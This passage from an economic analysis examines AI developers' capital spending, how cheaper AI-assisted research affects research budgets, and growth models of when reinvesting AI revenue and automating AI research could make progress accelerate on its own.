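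The main worry is that several losses could happen at once. If investors stopped funding a large developer, its cloud supplier could lose a customer and see its stake in the developer fall in value in the same month. Alphabet might also have to pay for buildings, because it has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet warns in its filing that it could be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

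Defenders of the spending reply that the cloud companies can't keep up with demand. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose by 48 per cent. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked customers. Jassy told investors that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

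The shortage is good evidence against the claim that the chips will stand idle today, but it doesn't show who pays for them. A developer spending its investors' money adds to the shortage just as much as a hospital paying from what it saves by using AI. Stronger evidence is that at least one large developer, Anthropic, can now pay its cloud bills from its customers' payments. But much of the cloud backlog may be contracts that, like Anthropic's, depend on future growth.

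### Shareholders and lenders in autumn 2026

Investors reacted very differently to the companies' third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell about 11 per cent in after-hours trading, although its revenue had grown 25 per cent and its spending plan was unchanged. Meta's rose almost 6 per cent after it raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Microsoft's rose 4 per cent, and Amazon's results disappointed investors.

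These reactions reflected more than spending. Alphabet missed forecasts for revenue and profit, partly because of the loss on its shareholdings, and used more cash than analysts expected. Microsoft beat profit forecasts, and its capital spending of $45.2 billion was $5.5 billion less than analysts had predicted. Investors seem willing to accept large AI budgets as long as the rest of the business meets their expectations.

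Lenders were still providing large sums. Alphabet's long-term debt doubled to $98.2 billion in the first half of 2026, before the further $28.7 billion in the third quarter, and some of its notes don't fall due until 2126. Its interest costs in the first half were $1.8 billion, six times as much as a year earlier but only about 2 per cent of its operating profit, so it could afford far more debt. The amount borrowed doesn't show whether lenders now want a higher return for the risk. That would appear first in the gap between Alphabet's interest rates and the government's.

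The four companies will probably need more outside money in 2027. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell by 70 per cent in a year, to $62.4 billion. Fitzgerald thinks their capital spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027, at least $260 billion more than they plan for 2026. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." Asianet Newsable reports that analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Meta will create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly so that it can raise money for AI without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company.

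## What happens to research budgets when AI makes research cheaper

An AI developer's research budget depends on the price of research and on how much money the developer has. Coding agents let the developer get the same result with fewer hours of staff time, and it can use this saving to spend less or to do more research.

### The price effect

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 research projects a year at $1 million each, and AI halves the cost of a project. If the laboratory runs 150 projects, its budget falls from $100 million to $75 million. At 200 projects it spends the same as before, and at 300 it spends $150 million. The budget grows only if the laboratory more than doubles the number of projects it runs.

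The effect of cheaper research on the budget depends on ε, the percentage by which the amount of research rises when its price falls by 1 per cent. The budget is price times quantity, so a 1 per cent fall in price changes it by about (ε − 1) per cent. As with firms' token bills, the budget grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1. If ε stays constant, halving the price multiplies the budget by 2<sup>ε−1</sup>, which is 0.71 for an ε of 0.5 and 2 for an ε of 2.

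The tax-credit studies estimate a long-run elasticity near 1 on average and close to zero at large, research-intensive firms, but few of those firms were in a race like the one between AI developers. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this is unlikely to cut its research budget because experiments have become cheaper. But if a laboratory runs short of good ideas, or of experienced people to judge the results, extra projects are worth less to it.

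In the short run, a laboratory has already paid for most of its staff and chips, so any staff time or computing capacity that AI frees up tends to stay in research. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes several teams that used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions and spent the saved time on other improvements, leaving OpenAI's payroll unchanged.

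Something similar happened with chips in August 2026, though the cause was a safety restriction, not a fall in price. OpenAI limited work on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

Research needs both labour and compute, and agents mainly make the labour cheaper. Suppose each $1 million project in the earlier 100-project example consists of $400,000 of labour and $600,000 of compute for experiments. If agents halve the labour cost, counting the cost of the agents as labour, a project costs $800,000. A laboratory that keeps its budget at $100 million can now run 125 projects. Its labour spending falls from $40 million to $25 million, and the $15 million difference raises its spending on experiments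 from $60 million to $75 million.

### How much AI the laboratories use themselves

Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that the value of its internal use of Claude first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026, Business Standard reports. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling about every month. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Yet Anthropic kept hiring, and its headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, to about 5,300 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

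The comparison with personnel costs overstates how much Claude costs Anthropic relative to its employees, because the company left out the shares it gives employees as pay and valued Claude at the prices it charges customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, so Claude use worth a dollar at customer prices costs the company roughly 15 cents in compute. In April, when the customer price of internal use matched the payroll, that use may have cost Anthropic only about a seventh of the payroll.

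It has probably grown well beyond that since. If internal use doubled every month, payroll grew with headcount (about 170 per cent a year), and the 15 cents still applied, the compute cost of internal use passed payroll around July and was about three times as large by September. Anthropic hasn't published the monthly figures needed to check this.

Customer prices still matter while chips are scarce, because a chip that runs Claude for an Anthropic engineer could be earning money from a customer. In that case, the lost revenue is a better measure of the company's cost than 15 cents. Once the company has idle chips, 15 cents is closer to the actual cost.

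OpenAI's figures show similar growth. In mid-August, the median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at customer prices. By October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. The growth fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

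Running time has grown as well. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Russian technology site iXBT gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, because the agent may spend it on an approach that fails. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise in "output" for the typical research employee since December. This can't mean research results and presumably refers to the text and code that agents produce.

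None of these figures measures the share of a research budget that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share and ask laboratories to publish it. When a laboratory pays for agents instead of hiring another engineer, the money usually stays within research spending but moves from salaries to compute. A laboratory's payroll may therefore grow slowly while its research budget grows fast.

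### How much cheaper research has become

Most estimates of the gain come from people who use the tools. Respondents to a 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of its tests of that model, gives a figure of roughly 4 times.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If a team with 60 per cent of its people plus agents is worth as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), which is within METR's range. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but people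 may find it easier to judge such a trade than to estimate their own productivity.

When research staff become more productive, the cost of research falls by a smaller proportion, because staff are only part of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If this holds for research in general and each project needs the same compute as before, making staff four times as productive would lower the cost of a project from 100 to about 75 (67 + 33/4). Doubling their productivity would lower the cost by 17 per cent, and making them 1.4 times as productive would lower it by 10 per cent.

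These figures leave out the cost of the agents. In the fourfold case, if a laboratory spends as much on agents for each project as it still spends on staff, the project's cost falls by 17 per cent instead of 25. At the rate internal use is growing, the cost of agents may soon matter more than the salaries they save. The calculation also assumes that experiments use the same amount of compute as before, but better-planned experiments may need less.

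The gain varies widely between tasks. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Harder tasks still took up staff time. In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

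*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this unevenness mathematically. As AI improves, each chip does more research work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements in the model, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. If agents write code almost for free but people must still choose which ideas to test, that choice limits the whole project and takes up a growing share of the labour cost. This may be one reason laboratories keep hiring. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

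Anthropic has also measured how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The share also doesn't measure cost, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and save very little if that quarter was already cheap.

The effect on progress looks smaller than the growth in agent use. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, although Anthropic stated in its November filing that it may soon reach that point. OpenAI tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to iXBT, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, while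 Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17 per cent difference is too small to mean much, because the two figures cover different periods and versions of the index. But such a small difference would be hard to reconcile with research suddenly becoming several times more productive, unless new ideas had become harder to find at the same time.

### Can cheap labour replace experiments?

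Cheaper labour will greatly reduce the cost of research if researchers and agents can make up for a lack of experiments. If every new idea needs a costly test, cheaper labour saves only on the labour itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the past choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek to try to find out which is true.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of research compute to staff when staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. A σ of zero means that it always needs the two in the same proportions. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages. If laboratories chose the cheapest mix of inputs, their response reveals σ through the equation

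ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. With 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. On that estimate, laboratories can replace experiments with labour fairly easily.

But the amount of compute needed for a useful experiment may grow with the size of the best models. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and testing it near the frontier takes more compute as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. They divided research compute by the compute used to train the laboratory's models and added training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically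 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can hardly replace near-frontier experiments.

Much depends on whether small experiments predict results at full scale. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. But this fixed advantage doesn't change σ. To change it, agents would have to make small tests more and more informative as models grow, and the past choices of human researchers can't show whether they will.

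The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The second ratio of research to training compute is about 27 times the first, though the two sources may define research differently.

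This assumption weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. The regression then mostly tests whether staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence about how well labour can replace experiments.

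The first estimate isn't stable either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would instead mean that cheaper labour increases the share of the budget that goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

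The next table applies the two estimates to the earlier hypothetical laboratory, which spends $40 million on labour and $60 million on experiments before agents halve the cost of labour. The table rounds the second estimate to zero.

| Elasticity of demand for research (ε) | Budget if σ = 0 | Of which experiments | Budget if σ = 2.58 | Of which experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $89 million | $67 million | $83 million | $28 million |
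| 1 | $100 million | $75 million | $100 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $125 million | $94 million | $145 million | $48 million |

The total budget still grows if and only if ε is above 1. Spending on experiments grows if ε is greater than σ. The laboratory spends more on experiments in all three rows when labour can't replace them, even where its total budget shrinks. When labour replaces experiments easily, the laboratory spends less on them in all three rows and buys much more labour instead.

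Agents also run on chips, so a laboratory that replaces experiments with agents may not buy less compute overall. If most of the $97 million of labour in the last row came from agents, the laboratory could spend far more on chips than before and still run fewer experiments. A rising compute bill is therefore compatible with either value of σ. Outsiders would need separate compute figures for experiments and for agents to tell which value is correct.

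OpenAI's experience provides some evidence for each side. It calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI had also gained much more compute, so agents may not have been the main cause. But its staff said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their agents. That trade would make no sense if experiments were the only bottleneck and nothing could replace them, so their answer suggests that labour can replace experiments to some extent, at least for three months and for the least valuable experiments.

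Even with generous assumptions, cheaper research explains little of the recent growth in budgets. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's research spending rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Suppose that staff became four times as productive over that year, that the agents cost nothing and that labour had been a third of research costs. If σ is zero, the cost of research fell by 25 per cent, and ε would have to be about 6.6 for this alone to multiply the budget by five, which is higher than any of the tax-credit estimates. If σ is 2.58, the cost fell by 56 per cent and ε would have to be about 3, still well above what those studies found for large, research-intensive firms. Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue and money from investors are more likely explanations.

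## The theory of when reinvestment speeds up progress

A growing research budget doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have long studied this problem, and their models show under what condition AI progress would speed up by itself.

### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that this prediction does not fit the record of industrialised countries. In his own model, long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth.

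Cunningham and colleagues apply his model to AI. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capabilities. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The improvement in a year, Ȧ, is

Ȧ = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>,

where L is the amount of research labour. λ is below 1 if researchers partly repeat each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. Suppose λ and β are both 1. If A doubles and the staff stays the same, the growth rate halves, so a laboratory must double its staff just to keep up its old pace.

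More generally, the steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. In this model, a one-off increase in research raises growth only temporarily. If a developer doubles the share of revenue it spends on research and then holds that share constant, progress speeds up at first. But the developer soon reaches harder problems, and growth falls back towards its old rate, although the developer's models stay better than they would have been.

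Population growth ultimately limits the number of human researchers, however much money a laboratory has. AI agents that can do research remove this limit, because a laboratory can run more of them by paying for more compute. Reinvestment could then affect the pace of progress in the long run too.

### When machines do the research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design even better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists are less sure. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on William Baumol's explanation of why services that are hard to automate become relatively expensive, and argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

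Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a day each and must be done in order. If agents do nine of them instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten. Agents can then shorten it further only by doing the remaining step too. So in the long run, how many tasks AI can take over matters more than how quickly it does the easy ones.

In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), once machines do enough of the work in both research and producing goods, technology and output grow ever faster and become infinite within a finite time. A real economy would hit some limit first, so this result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up a great deal. In the same model, automating enough of production is sufficient by itself, because machines then make the output that pays for more machines.

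*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several industries that improve each other's research. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent and chip research by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Alone, each industry's growth would slow down as it advanced, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth in both accelerates. If each industry's improvement sped up the other's research by only 0.3 per cent, the total would be 0.9 per cent and growth would slow down.

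When the links between industries are unequal, Davidson and colleagues put all the elasticities in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the industries amplify each other's progress. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. Higher output also funds more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological ones.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Their more useful result is that a little automation outside software may matter a lot, because it lets progress in software help other industries, whose progress then helps software. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, a condition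 the ten-step project doesn't meet.

### The strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow stands for an elasticity. They calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.6 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

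Improving algorithms also makes further improvements harder to find. If this slows discovery by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, a loop with a strength of 1.2 has a net effect of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Discovery then speeds up by less than the algorithms improve, so their growth rate falls. Progress accelerates on its own only if the net effect is above 1, which here requires a loop strength above 1.5. Dividing 1.2 by 1.5 gives an adjusted strength of 0.8, for which the threshold is again 1.

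When economic loops are included, Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that three adjusted strengths add up to more than 1. In the table, ε(X, Z) is the elasticity of X with respect to Z. C is AI capabilities, Y is output (GDP or one developer's revenue), T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute for running AI researchers.

| Loop | Adjusted strength | What happens |
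|---|---|---|
| Research | ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)] | Better AI helps to find better algorithms |
| Money for training | ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] | Better AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data |
| Money for research | ε(C, A) × ε(Y, C) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)] | Better AI raises output, which pays for experiments and AI researchers |

If capabilities don't affect output, ε(Y, C) is zero and only the research loop remains. The condition also assumes that neither the algorithms' effect on their own improvement nor the loop through training is strong enough on its own to cause acceleration.

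The formula contains no reinvestment rate, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that when output rises by 1 per cent, the amount of new compute and data that developers acquire each year also rises by 1 per cent. A developer that always spends 10 per cent of its revenue on chips meets this assumption, and so does one that always spends 60 per cent. The second developer gets more compute, and its models will be better, but the strength of the loop is the same.

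A reinvestment rate that changes as revenue grows does affect the loop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of revenue growth over the previous year. If spending on new compute followed that pattern in the long run, the economic loops would be about half as strong as the formula implies. The third quarter's ratio of 1.5 would make them stronger, but short-term compute inflated that figure.

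*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the speed of progress and its ability to sustain itself. It has a closely related threshold of one, and notes that more spending, compute or staff can speed up progress without moving a system across that threshold.

Loops with a combined strength below 1 still speed up progress. Suppose each point of progress leads to another half point through all the loops together. That half point leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on, for a total of two points. With constant elasticities and a combined strength of s, the loops multiply long-run growth in capabilities by 1/(1 − s), so a strength of 0.5 doubles growth and a strength of 0.8 makes it five times as fast. This growth still depends on something outside the loops, such as a growing number of human researchers, whereas growth with a strength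 above 1 does not.

### Does AI improve research enough?

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the research loop alone, writing its strength as the product of three quantities: the return to research, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. "Research effort" is a single measure that combines staff, experiments and AI researchers.

One estimate of the return to research comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. If effort has to triple for efficiency to triple, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

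The effect of algorithms on capabilities can be estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. When capabilities are measured as e<sup>ECI</sup>, data on past models give an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to training compute, so tripling training compute adds about 7 ECI points and multiplying it by ten adds about 15.

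These numbers match the measured trend fairly well. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10 points a year, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would add another 7. The total of 16 or 17 is slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

The third quantity is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold it must reach. With a return of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

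They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from coding tools. If staff have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the gain per point is 4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1, or 9 per cent. Dividing this by the threshold gives a loop strength of almost 0.6. For the loop strength to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the 16 points.

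The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it comes from staff who used a different model, Mythos Preview. It also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If the gain lowers the total cost of research by only a quarter, the same budget buys a third more research. That is an increase of less than 2 per cent per ECI point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.1.

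But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the gain per point would be about 17 per cent in log terms, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the entire training process. The table shows what these estimates would imply, along with a hypothetical case in which research effort grows faster.

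| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold (hypothetical) | 0.7 | 23% |

With tenfold algorithmic progress, the 9 per cent estimate is above the threshold. The last row may become realistic as laboratories run more agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on, even if we ignore any uncertainty about money.

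### Adding the money that AI earns

Cunningham and colleagues leave calibrating the economic loops to future work. A rough calculation is possible for one route, in which better models bring in more revenue and the revenue pays for more training compute.

Gaining 15 ECI points requires ten times the training compute, so at constant compute prices a developer needs about ten times the revenue to pay for the next 15 points. If its last 15 points raised revenue tenfold, the loop has a strength of about 1. If they only tripled revenue, the developer can afford three times the compute, which adds about 7 points, so the strength is about 0.5.

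Both cases have some basis in recent data. AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while Anthropic's grew more than tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025. At about 15 points a year, revenue that triples annually grows by about 7 per cent per point (ln 3 / 15), and revenue that rises tenfold grows by about 15 per cent per point (ln 10 / 15). Multiplying these rates by 6.5 gives the same strengths of about 0.5 and 1.0.

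This calculation overstates the loop, partly because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Revenue also grows as more firms hear about a tool, finish their security checks or learn to use it. If developers had stopped improving their models in January 2026, many hospitals and banks would still have bought their first subscriptions later that year. If half of revenue growth, in log terms, comes from this wider adoption, the loop is half as strong as the calculation implies.

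Investors also provide much of developers' budgets. Suppose customers pay for 40 per cent of a budget and investors pay for the rest. If revenue rises by 10 per cent and investors provide the same amount as before, the budget rises by only 4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating Y as the whole budget instead, which would include any extra money that investors provide because a model has improved. But nobody has good estimates of how much investors provide for that reason, rather than because of lower interest rates or general enthusiasm about AI.

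One company can also grow by taking business from another. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A developer that stopped improving would soon lose customers, so one more ECI point may be worth more to a developer than the trend suggests. But if the developer gains only what a rival loses, the industry as a whole has no more money for research than before.

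The next table combines the training-compute loop with the research loop. A fourfold productivity gain gives a research loop of 0.56, and a twofold gain, the upper end of METR's survey range, gives 0.28.

| Revenue growth per 15 ECI points | Part of growth due to better AI | Training-compute loop | Total with fourfold research gain | Total with twofold research gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
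| 3-fold | Half | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold | All | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| 10-fold | Half | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.78 |

The totals range from 0.5 to 1.6, so plausible assumptions can put the total above or below the threshold of 1. The totals would be higher if they included data and the revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers. But the higher totals are hard to reconcile with the steady rise of the ECI since late 2024. If the total had been well above 1 throughout that time, each year's gain should have been clearly larger than the last, especially as investors were also adding outside money. Values somewhat below 1 fit better, though developers order compute more than a year ahead, so the effects of the latest revenue may not have appeared yet.

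The loop is much weaker if Y is GDP. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. If capabilities rise by 45 points in that time, output grows by less than 0.02 per cent per point, and the loop through training compute has a strength of about 0.001. A developer's revenue can grow tenfold while the economy hardly changes, but only while AI is a small part of the economy. Epoch AI puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Ten times as much would be 14 per cent of today's GDP, and a hundred times as much would exceed it. Cheaper chips would postpone this limit, but beyond some point the loop can continue only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

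### Compute and coordination as bottlenecks

The calculations so far use constant elasticities, but many objections to a self-sustaining acceleration are reasons to think the elasticities will fall. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capabilities equal T times the smaller of A and T. As long as A is smaller, better algorithms and more compute both help. Once A is larger than T, capabilities equal T<sup>2</sup>, and better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute.

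This would stop the research loop but strengthen the economic one. A 1 per cent increase in compute raises capabilities by 1 per cent when A is smaller than T, and by 2 per cent when A is larger. Money for chips would then matter more than clever agents. The same may be true of experiments, but Whitfill and Wu's data don't show whether cheap labour can replace compute there.

The claim about algorithms can also be disputed. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to keep getting more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

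Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could improve dramatically within months even with a fixed amount of compute. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return to research above 1. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so a return above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues' value of exactly 1 would put such a laboratory at the threshold, where a small error in either growth rate could change whether progress accelerates.

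In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that a laboratory could make good use of so many researchers. Two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. Some experiments must also wait for the results of others, and extra researchers can't shorten that sequence. He compares this to a robot factory, which can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires.

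Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. Anthropic, by comparison, has about 5,300 employees. Laboratories would need much better ways to divide and coordinate research to use even a small part of that capacity well. Trammell writes that if those methods improve as fast as the number of agents grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, progress becomes faster but does not accelerate indefinitely.

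Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly. AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and each agent may become more intelligent over time. Their main weakness today is that they think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

An experiment by METR gives some support to the worry about diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers compete to train quickly. They found improvements cheaply at first but levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Each further 1 per cent of speed cost about $2,500 in labour for human contributors. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that paying for more agent time currently adds little to the research loop. However, the published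 curve comes from a single run, and a later model might find more improvements.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may also improve only some parts of model training, in which case growth would speed up temporarily. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes. If AI makes one of them ten times as fast, the run takes 55 hours instead of 100. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only another 4.5 hours, because the other process still takes 50. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

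Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which create value in the wider economy. The research loop needs only narrow ones. Agents are likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. They may improve much less at advising a patient or running a factory, where checking an answer takes longer and good data are scarce. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while most customers notice little change.

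This distinction matters for reinvestment because customers pay for what AI does for them. If progress is mainly narrow, ε(Y, C) falls and the economic loops weaken, even while scores on research benchmarks rise quickly. But programming is useful both for AI research and for paying customers, so part of a narrow acceleration would still earn money. Narrow systems might also discover methods with much wider uses, such as algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. Such algorithms, or AI systems that help design their own training tasks, could relieve the shortage of data that Cunningham and colleagues list as a possible bottleneck.

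### Slow physical investment

A developer can put a better algorithm to use within weeks, but data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer, which will slow the growth of compute. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. In early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion. Epoch AI thinks investors would rather fund a tenfold expansion and look at the returns before deciding whether to continue.

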